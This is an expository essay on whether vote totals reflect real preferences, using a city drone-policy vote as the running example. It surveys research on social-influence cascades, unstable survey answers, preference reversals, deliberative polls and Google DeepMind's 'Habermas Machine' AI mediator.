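Downloading a song is not much like voting on a law, because listeners didn't have to agree on anything and, with 48 songs to choose from, had good reason to let the download counts guide them. Residents choosing among three drone policies have less need of that shortcut. But Salganik and colleagues' conclusion that markets under social influence "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences" may apply even more to residents who have no preference yet and form one because of the vote total.

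Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested something closer to voting in an experiment published in 2013. On a news site where readers vote comments up or down, they randomly gave 4,049 comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote as soon as they were posted, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments alone. The false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. The false down-vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. The effect varied by subject, and politics was among the subjects where early approval attracted more approval. If votes on drones work the same way, a company would gain more by faking early support for its own proposal than by faking opposition to its rivals' proposals.

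### How a few early votes can decide everything

People may have good reasons to follow a running total. In an information cascade, a model that economists developed in the early 1990s, people vote one after another, and later voters sensibly ignore their own evidence because the earlier votes seem to provide stronger evidence.

Suppose the question is factual, such as whether drones will reduce traffic, and each resident has separate evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. The first resident votes according to her evidence. So does the second, even if it contradicts the first vote, since the two pieces of evidence then balance. If the first two votes agree, the third resident should copy them even if her own evidence disagrees, because it is outweighed two to one. The fourth resident therefore learns nothing from the third vote and should also copy the first two, as should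 everyone after her.

The first two residents are both right with probability 0.6², or 36%, and both wrong with probability 0.4², or 16%. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31%

On average, it takes fewer than four votes to reach this point. A million residents may then vote almost unanimously based on the evidence of the first few. If 101 residents with equally reliable evidence voted independently, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

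Real voters see a total rather than the sequence of votes, and many will trust their own evidence more than the model assumes. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, the model applies only to questions of fact. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. The noise of one public trial flight could outweigh that evidence and lead later residents to vote differently.

### When everyone reacts to everyone else

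Some recent models drop the order of voting and let people revise their rankings repeatedly. In Boudourides (2026), *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, each person averages the Borda scores that the people they follow give to each option and moves towards the resulting ranking. In this model, the rankings a city would like to measure are partly the result of aggregation by each resident.

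Boudourides shows that opinions need not settle when people change their rankings in response to other people's. Suppose 600,000 homeowners all favour a ban, 400,000 tenants all favour free permission, and each group adopts the other's ranking every night. Support for the ban falls from 60% to 40% after the first night, returns to 60% after the second, and keeps alternating, so the result depends on which day the vote closes. Groups that never change their minds, such as parties or campaigners, can also keep everyone else moving back and forth.

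The total can also stay the same while people change their rankings. This happens if, every night, the nurse adopts the ranking the shopkeeper held that day, the shopkeeper adopts the engineer's and the engineer adopts the nurse's.

These results are mathematical, and Boudourides does not claim that a real city behaves this way. The homeowners and tenants keep swapping only because they all move at once. If the homeowners moved first, both groups would favour free permission and stop swapping. An app that publishes its total at midnight might encourage people to react at the same time, while one that updates continuously would spread their reactions out.

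### Keeping early votes from deciding later ones

The city could find out how much its running total influences votes by copying the music experiment. It could divide app users at random into eight groups that each see only their own group's total, and a ninth that sees no total. If support for the policies differs between groups by more than chance would explain, the totals are affecting the result.

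Hiding the total until the vote closes is the surest way to prevent this, and it also makes free riding harder. Officials could still see the count and apply a stopping rule, so the city could decide just as soon. But residents would have to trust those officials, and they could not notice a suspicious jump in the count early enough to challenge it. They also could not see that their favourite had no chance and switch to an acceptable compromise. Newspapers or drone companies could still publish polls, which may be less accurate than the official count.

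A less secretive option is to show the total only to people who have voted. The app could record each resident's first vote before she sees the total and let her change it afterwards. The first votes would be nearly independent as long as few people shared the total. The council could then compare the first votes with the final votes, though it would have to decide which count was binding. If the final count were binding, some residents would vote carelessly the first time just to see the total.

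Delaying publication of the running total may be enough to prevent cascades. In the earlier example, hiding the first 101 votes would cut the chance of a wrong cascade from 31% to about 2%. If a million votes were spread evenly over 30 days, the first 101 would arrive in less than five minutes. The 2% figure assumes that each resident's evidence is independent and that early voters resemble later ones. If the first 101 votes came from a company's employees, the city would have to hide the total for days, until ordinary residents had voted. Even an accurate early total can attract more support for the leading option, as happened with the popular songs.

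A cooling-off period, during which a winning option must keep its lead before it takes effect, reduces the influence of temporary swings in opinion. If a crash moves support by eight points and half of the effect wears off every five days, only about one point remains after two weeks. The vote stays open to public view, but every decision takes two weeks longer, including urgent ones. Waiting is also less useful against social influence, since in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment a single false vote still affected the final scores. An information cascade could last through the whole period unless residents learned something new, so the city would do better to run trial flights during those two weeks than to just wait.

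## Whether answers on unfamiliar issues are preferences

Hiding the running total keeps other people from influencing a resident's first answer, but this is worth doing only if that answer reflects something she wants. Researchers have been checking whether people's answers do so since the 1950s, often by asking them about the same thing twice.

### The same people, two years later

The political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers given two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second, and 0 that they did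 not help predict them.

Converse rejected the explanation that people had simply changed their minds. Answers four years apart were typically as alike as answers two years apart. If opinions had drifted steadily, a correlation of 0.4 after two years would have fallen to about 0.16 after four (0.4 × 0.4). Overall support for each policy also barely moved, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to offset those in the other almost exactly.

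Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. This can be tested with the third interview. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If 20 people in 100 have an opinion on this, about 40 of the other 80 will switch sides between the first two interviews, and the remaining 40 will repeat themselves by chance. In the third interview, half of the 40 switchers should repeat their second answer. Two-thirds of the 60 who had been consistent should repeat theirs, 20 out of conviction and 20 by chance. The real answers to this question fitted the model almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of Americans had an opinion on it. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

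Achen reanalyzed these interviews and argued that vague questions make people's answers fluctuate. If he was right, averaging answers to several questions should give a more stable measure of opinion. Suppose half the variation in answers to one question comes from lasting differences between people and half from random error. The correlation between two interviews is then 0.5. Averaging four such questions cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the correlation to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, used this method to argue that stable opinions are widespread, at least on broad areas of policy.

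However, averaging reduces random variation whatever its source. In Zaller's sampling model, too, a person's average over many questions would be steadier than any single answer, so a higher correlation does not show that the questions were at fault. An average also measures something broader than a vote does. If the city averaged a resident's answers about noise, jobs, privacy and delivery times, it would learn her general attitude to drones, but not whether she would accept 40 flights a day over her street.

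A better test compares people who answered the same questions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, used a panel of 475 Americans who gave their views on four economic policies in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four answers raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. Freeder and colleagues then divided people by how many times they could correctly say which presidential candidate was the more liberal on an issue:

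| Issues on which a person placed the candidates correctly in both years | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

Everyone had answered the same four questions, so poor wording alone cannot easily explain the gap. General knowledge of politics made much less difference. Other American and British panels gave similar results, and Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

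The finding does not settle whether knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable. People may copy their party's position, or they may already care about an issue and learn where the parties stand as a result. Either way, the finding is discouraging for a new issue like drones, because residents can't know which position goes with which party until the parties take sides. Answers may become steadier after that, but partly because residents have adopted their party's line.

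Researchers disagree about how much of the instability is measurement error. *Static stability and evolving constraint* reports that, after a statistical correction for such error, preferences were surprisingly stable even among less sophisticated voters in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. Lauderdale and his co-authors divide answers into a part that people's other political views predict, a part that is personal but stable, and an unstable part, which they do not try to split into measurement error and answers from people with no attitude. The distinction matters to the city because a clearer question could reduce measurement error but would not give an opinion to a resident who has none.

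### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. According to Smith, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. HuffPost describes one of the team's experiments, in which the share who took a side fell from 24% to 4% when people could also say that they hadn't thought much about the issue.

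In 2013, HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question with 334 Americans. Although respondents could answer "unsure", 15% expressed an opinion, with 9% for repeal and 6% against. In a British version that Jones describes in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, 18% took a side and split evenly. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

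A voting app that counted only the people who took a side could report such answers as a clear mandate. If a million residents answered as the 334 Americans did about the nonexistent law, 90,000 would vote for repeal and 60,000 against, and the app would show a 60% majority for repeal.

People were more willing to give an opinion when told a politician's position. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* describes a 1995 poll in which the *Washington Post* told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act, and 43% expressed an opinion. In the 2013 poll, HuffPost and YouGov told one group of more than 600 people that President Obama favoured repeal, and 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. They told another group that Republicans in Congress favoured repeal, and 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed.

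These answers were not random, even though nobody could have known anything about the act. Smith says people often guess what an unfamiliar law is about and then apply a general attitude. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two real but very obscure laws, between 26% and 31% offered opinions. One of the laws, the Monetary Control Act, concerned bank regulation, but some people apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure and supported it because they opposed inflation. Their support reflected a real dislike of inflation but gave Congress no information about their views on bank regulation.

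People who guess from a name or a politician's endorsement tend to guess in the same direction, so their answers are unlikely to cancel out as meaningless answers do in Converse's model, where people without opinions are equally likely to choose either side. If the council calls its proposal the Clean Skies Plan, many residents may support it because they want clean air, whatever the plan would do about drones.

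Offering a "don't know" option reduces such answers but can also remove real preferences. In a national survey about wind energy in the 1970s, 45% of the people who answered "don't know" had thought about wind power but were torn between arguments on both sides. The city's app should therefore have separate buttons for "I haven't thought about this" and "I can't decide". If many residents choose the first, that would be a reason to wait. A high count for the second might mean that residents want a compromise that is not on the ballot.

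A knowledge quiz would be a worse way to decide whose answers to count, because people can have sensible preferences without knowing every relevant fact. Many opinions in one Gallup poll did rest on very few facts. Of those polled, 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, but 25% did not know whether the current budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. But Smith points out that someone who opposes minimum wages in principle can sensibly oppose an increase without knowing the current rate. Similarly, the nurse doesn't need to know a drone's weight to object to being woken by one.

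### First opinions about new technologies

Unlike the Public Affairs Act, delivery drones exist, so answers about them should have more substance. Studies of other new technologies show how people form a first opinion when they know little but can imagine what the technology might do.

In a 2009 experiment, Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. Most participants had heard little or nothing about the technology. People's broader outlook made little difference to their answers if they had not read the account. Among those who read it, people who valued individual enterprise and respect for authority became more favourable, while those who valued equality and collective action became more worried.

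These readers formed an opinion during the study, but they based it on values they already held. If they had taken part again a month later, many might have reached the same opinion from the same values. The experiment also suggests that a council's fair leaflet about drones may not bring residents closer to agreement. Residents who barely disagree at first may disagree sharply once they know enough to see how the issue relates to their values.

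The first arguments people hear can also influence how they treat later ones. In a 2011 study of opinions on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found that adding scientific facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. They also found that once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour. So if the delivery company advertises before the city publishes its noise measurements, residents may interpret the measurements differently than if they had seen them first. Their answers could become stable within days and still depend partly on which they saw first.

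### Consistency when money is at stake

Survey answers cost nothing, so economists suspected that people would take more care with money at stake. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had run one of their preference-reversal studies on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer gamble and the long shot in Slovic's example came from this study. They also carried possible losses of 24 and 5 chips, which made both worth 9 chips on average:

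Safer gamble: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

A gambler therefore had little reason to prefer either bet, and anything that drew attention to the chances or the prizes could determine which one they chose. Choices this close might exaggerate how unstable preferences are in general, but Slovic reports that a substantial share of people still reversed their preferences when Werner Pommerehne and his colleagues later raised the stakes and gave one bet in each pair a higher average payoff.

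The incentives that Grether and Plott offered had not removed the reversals either. In 1982 Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each person and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, though still many. Paying residents to answer carefully would therefore not be enough to make their answers consistent, at least without the repetition and penalties used in the later market experiments.

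Reversals are less common when the prizes are not money. When researchers offered prizes such as dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. In another study, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher cash value on the $2,500. Because naming a price draws attention to money, a city that wants to compare quiet with household savings would do well to have residents choose between policies as well as name prices.

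### Prices that follow a random number

In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested an even less relevant influence, the last two digits of a person's social security number. They asked business students to write those digits as a price in dollars and say whether they would pay it for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that some of them would really have to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

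Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a rare wine more than an ordinary one. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because people were consistent about which product was worth more but based their overall price level on a meaningless number. In a related experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They asked for more if the researchers had first mentioned 50 cents instead of 10 cents, and in both cases they asked for more when the noise was longer.

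If this applied to drones, the council could learn from residents' prices that they mind 50 flights more than 20, but not whether avoiding either is worth $5 a month to them. Personal agents that bargain over flight paths would have the same problem, because bargaining requires a dollar amount. A resident whose agent first suggested $50 for a quiet morning might end up with a different price from a neighbour whose agent suggested $10.

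Later studies found much weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers had very little influence on the prices people gave for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that chance could explain. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found that an obviously uninformative random price had no detectable effect on how a large sample of people valued a bottle of wine.

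These failures cast doubt on the idea that any number people happen to see can change what they will pay, but they give less reason to doubt that informative-looking numbers can. A resident may ignore a number she knows came from a lottery machine, but she could reasonably take "most households accept $15" on the city's app as a clue to what flights are worth. She also has no shop price for a quiet morning to compare it with. The city could test for this effect by showing different suggested sums to random groups of residents and checking whether their answers vary with the sums.

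### Grading answers instead of assuming they are preferences

Developers of AI language models collect a large number of opinions about unfamiliar things. They pay people to rate a model's responses, then train the model to produce responses that such people would rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether these ratings are preferences before combining them. They describe four types of answer and suggest a different treatment for each. The examples below come from people who rated the same exchange more than once, on a 100-point scale:

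| Type of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | a routine reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 | leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | a neutral reply about a celebrity as a role model gets 87 and 54 | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | a reply that merely repeats the question gets 47 and 1 | fix the task or screen the raters |
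| Genuine preference, not yet settled | a reply that agrees with a political statement gets 63 and 85 | keep |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat these types as points on a scale rather than separate categories. For example, someone who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which may still be worth counting.

They propose three main ways to tell the types apart. Repetition means giving somebody the same item on another occasion, and very different answers suggest a non-attitude. Rewording means changing how the question is phrased but not what it asks, and different answers suggest that the person constructed a preference from the wording. Reordering means swapping the order of the options, which identifies people who pick whichever comes first. Their main experiments used repetition and rewording.

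In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. The cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the share classified as non-attitudes (57%) does not apply to all ratings. The classification also depends on judgement, because they mainly called a case a non-attitude if they could not imagine a reasonable preference about the content. Their finding that greetings attract non-attitudes therefore follows largely from their definition. A person who cares whether a chatbot sounds friendly could well have a preference about greetings.

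In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of the same request 0. Other pairs are less clearly equivalent. In one, both questions ask how to take an app apart, but only one rules out exploiting what the person finds, so people who rated them differently may have noticed that difference.

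### What a filter would discard

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority judgement on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

This shows that the choice of whom to count greatly affects the result, but not that filtering improves it. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates every request above 90 will always pass the test because her ratings can't differ by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale to distinguish between requests can fail it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that age, ideology and similar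 traits were weak predictors of it, so developers cannot screen out a recognisable group of careless people.

Filtering voters would be harder to justify than filtering paid raters. Suppose half the city answers consistently, and 54% of that half want a ban on drones, compared with 42% of the other half. Support for the ban is 48% if everyone is counted and 54% if the inconsistent half is discarded, so the filter would decide the result. It would also exclude a resident who gives different answers because she wants both quiet and same-day medicine, even though she may have more at stake than a neighbour who has never changed his mind.

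People can also answer a question consistently but understand it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Adding up their ratings then mixes two different judgements. On the city's ballot, some residents might take "safe drones" to mean drones that don't crash, and others to mean drones without cameras. Repeating the question would not reveal this, so the city would have to ask a few residents what they thought the phrase meant.

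### Testing the question before counting the votes

The city can avoid disqualifying anybody by testing the question on random samples and using the results to decide how much to rely on the vote:

| Test | What the city does | What it may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out | offers "haven't thought about it" and "can't decide" | answers given only to be polite | people who opt out to save effort |
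| Repetition | asks a sample again a few weeks later | answers that do not last | people who remember their answer and repeat it |
| Rewording | gives equivalent questions to two random groups | answers that depend on the wording | a slant that both wordings share |
| Reordering | shuffles the options | people who tap the first box | problems unrelated to position |
| Interviews | asks a few dozen people what the options mean | people who are answering different questions | rare misunderstandings |

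Under Converse's model, the repetition test can be used to estimate how many residents have a settled view. If a share s of residents always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If 80% of the sample repeat their answers, s is 60%, and 40% of residents may have no settled view. This estimate is approximate, because some people will have changed their minds for good reasons and others will have remembered what they said.

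Even if 40% of residents have no settled view, the vote may still match the majority view among the rest. Suppose 55% of the residents with settled views want to permit drones. If everyone else answers at random, total support is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 50%, or 53%, and permission still wins. But if the wording leads the unsettled group to oppose drones by 60 to 40, total support falls to 49% and the result reverses. The council therefore needs to repeat the question to see roughly how many people could be swayed in this way, and to reword it to help show whether the question is swaying them.

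The importance of a difference between wordings also depends on how close support is to 50%. If 62% of residents support drones under one wording and 57% under the other, the council can be fairly confident that a majority is in favour, at least under the kinds of question it has tried. The same five-point difference would matter much more if the figures were 52% and 47%, because only one wording would show majority support.

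People give more stable answers to some questions than to others. In Converse's interviews, people were most consistent about which party they supported, and fairly consistent about school desegregation, which affected a group they could easily picture. They were much less consistent about foreign aid and the proper roles of government and business. People who had raised an issue themselves also gave steadier answers on it. A general vote on "the future of urban air logistics" would probably draw unstable answers. Residents are more likely to give a lasting answer about whether drones may fly over their bedrooms before seven in the morning, especially if they have heard a drone before.

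## Whether deliberation produces preferences fit to aggregate

A clearer question helps residents who already have a view about drones. Others might form one by discussing drones with their neighbours, and some theorists think such discussion would also make everyone's preferences easier to combine.

### Agreement on what the issue is about

In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster described a bold version of this idea, in which rational discussion tends to make people unanimous, so that nobody needs an aggregation rule. A city of a million will never be unanimous. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) mentions critics who also think full consensus is hostile to pluralism.

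Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, made the more modest claim that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argued that the two traditions could be reconciled, though most people thought they were at odds. Their argument rests on a distinction that List (2002) drew in *Two Concepts of Agreement* between agreeing on what to do and agreeing, at a "meta-level", on what the choice is about.

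Agreement of the second kind takes three steps. Residents first agree on what the main trade-off is, such as quiet against fast delivery. They then place the options in the same order along it, from the ban through limits to unrestricted permission. Finally, each resident picks a favourite and ranks the other options lower the further they are from that favourite.

The engineer caused the earlier majority cycle by ranking limits last. Suppose she learns in a discussion that the limits would remove most of the noise she expected. She still ranks free permission first but now ranks limits second. Limits then beat both alternatives by two votes to one, although she, the nurse and the shopkeeper still have different favourites. If everyone's preferences fit along one line in this way, Black's theorem rules out a cycle.

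Preferences can also come to fit one line without much thought. If parties or campaign groups have already arranged the options from strict to permissive, residents may simply copy the ranking of the group they trust, and their ballots would look the same as if they had thought the options through.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. The organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups, whose moderators try to let everyone speak and do not push for or against consensus. Each group prepares questions for panels of experts and policy-makers who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the interview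 questions again.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine of these polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to a single line. Their measure is

S = m/n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. To find m, one tries every possible order of the options and counts how many people's rankings fit each. For the original rankings of the nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer, every order fits two people, so S is 2/3. That is the lowest possible value with three options if nobody has ties. The minimum is 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five. Cycles become less likely as S rises, and they are impossible when it reaches 1.

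The polls covered thirteen issues, with between 132 and 343 participants each. Six polls, commissioned by Texas electric utilities, were about how to meet future demand for power, and three of these also covered broader goals such as low cost. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the local airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue between towns. The other two polls were about the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

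| Issues | Earlier public attention | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six on Texas electricity policies, one on New Haven tax sharing | low | 0.486 | 0.627 |
| Three on Texas electricity goals | moderate | 0.308 | 0.424 |
| New Haven airport, British monarchy, Australian head of state | high | 0.751 | 0.745 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the number of options differed. S rose by 0.10 on average, almost entirely on issues that had received little or moderate attention. List and colleagues suggest that everyday conversation had already organised opinion on the prominent issues. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on tax sharing, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing.

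This is encouraging for a new issue like drones, which most people have hardly discussed. But the Texans had been paying electricity bills for years, and the organisers had already fixed the options. On an emerging issue, whoever writes the briefing materials would also help decide which trade-off people discuss.

Participants' first choices became more divided on nine of the thirteen issues. In the poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 69% of first choices were for wind or solar power before the weekend. Afterwards, 51% were for conservation and 29% for wind or solar, yet S rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

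Learning seems to explain part of the effect. On the ten issues for which List and colleagues could measure knowledge, S rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. The discussions themselves also seem to contribute. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Preferences on tax sharing moved closer to one line mostly while people were discussing it.

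Still, all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before the weekend, so the discussions removed no cycles, but they changed the winner on eight issues. For a council, that change is the more important effect, and it makes the choice of briefing materials and experts more important.

Judging by the published counts, part of the increase in S may have come from participants settling on a single first choice. In the SWEPCO poll, 149 of 232 participants had one before the weekend and 224 had one afterwards. Someone without a single first choice cannot have single-peaked preferences as List and colleagues define them. Among participants who did have one, the share whose rankings fitted the best line fell slightly, from 63% to 58%, and two other Texas polls show a similar fall. In some of the polls, discussion may therefore have helped people form a preference more than it brought existing preferences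 into line. On tax sharing, however, the share whose rankings fitted the best line rose from 57% to 82%.

### When discussion divides people

Discussion among people who already lean the same way often pushes them further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

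Deliberative polls reduce this risk by mixing people at random. A city that relied on neighbourhood meetings would lack this protection, because residents under the main flight path would mostly meet others who had lost sleep, while residents elsewhere would meet people who enjoyed the fast deliveries.

Discussion may make even a mixed group's preferences less coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated rational discussion and found that when participants strongly favoured their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles and other incoherent group preferences instead of removing them, whether or not the participants agreed on what the issue was about. Because the participants were simulated, the result shows a way that discussion could fail but not how often it does.

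Participants may also have unequal influence. In a 2012 study of five-person groups, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority rule. The gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous. Even if a moderator invites quiet people to speak, the others may give their arguments less weight.

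Nor does a polite and well-run discussion guarantee better reasoning. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes an index that checks whether people who share reasons also share preferences. Participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank the policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do, and take the gap between the two figures. The index is

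1 − 2 × (average gap)

The nurse's and the shopkeeper's rankings have a correlation of −0.5. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the gap is 0.8, which suggests that at least one of them has not worked out what their concerns imply for the vote. If discussion cut the average gap across all pairs from 0.4 to 0.2, the index would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, even if people disagreed about drones as much as before. According to Flechtner, researchers have validated the index in nineteen cases, and it rises reliably in successful deliberations. Other research he cites found that respectful, well-facilitated discussions can fail to improve reasoning.

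There is less evidence on whether the effects last. List and colleagues compared answers from before and immediately after the event. In 2019 Fishkin and others brought more than 500 American voters to a weekend event, America in One Room. A year later, participants' voting still differed from that of a control group, which the researchers attributed to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that people's rankings of policies would still fit one line after a year.

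### The Habermas Machine

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, note that face-to-face deliberation is often limited to 100 or 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fishkin describes a trilemma between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. A mass vote gives up careful thinking, while a deliberative poll gives up including everyone.

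Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that might ease this trade-off and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how this "Habermas Machine" works:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
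2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select which drafts to show, and nearly identical drafts do not split the vote.
4. Participants rank the selected drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms. Participants rank these too and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

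This takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the whole sample as representative, but most participants came from an online recruitment platform. Only a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people was chosen to match the population.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training who could earn a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. The revisions gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average.

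Opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split 80–20 scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise similarly when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the gain may come from mediation in general.

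In the virtual assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert evidence, so they could learn only from one another's arguments as the machine presented them.

These experiments do not test Dryzek and List's claim, because they measured whether people agreed with single positions, such as lowering the voting age, and not whether their rankings of three or more options were consistent with the options lying along a single line. The results also differ from those of the deliberative polls partly because of design. Moderators in the polls were trained to be neutral about consensus, whereas Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that as many people as possible would endorse.

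### Whether the common ground is real

Everybody may endorse a statement only because it is vague. Suppose the machine generates the statement that drones should fly "where they benefit residents without causing unreasonable disturbance". The nurse thinks any flight before noon is unreasonable, and the delivery company plans to start at six. Both can endorse the statement, but the council can't tell from it when flights may begin.

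The results partly support this worry. After 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but not fairer as summaries of what people had written. But agreement also rose on survey statements that were identical before and after the discussion, which clever wording in the group statement could not easily explain.

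Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. That is a reasonable aim for a summary, but the council could not then treat endorsement as support for a policy. It could find out what endorsers had agreed to by asking them whether the statement would allow a flight at 6:30, or 40 flights a day over one street.

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion to be steered towards consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Private mediation protects people from social pressure, but participants might finish without hearing each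 other speak.

### From five people to a million

The AI mediator has been useful in groups of five, but nobody yet knows whether it would work for a city. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included opinions that nobody had expressed.

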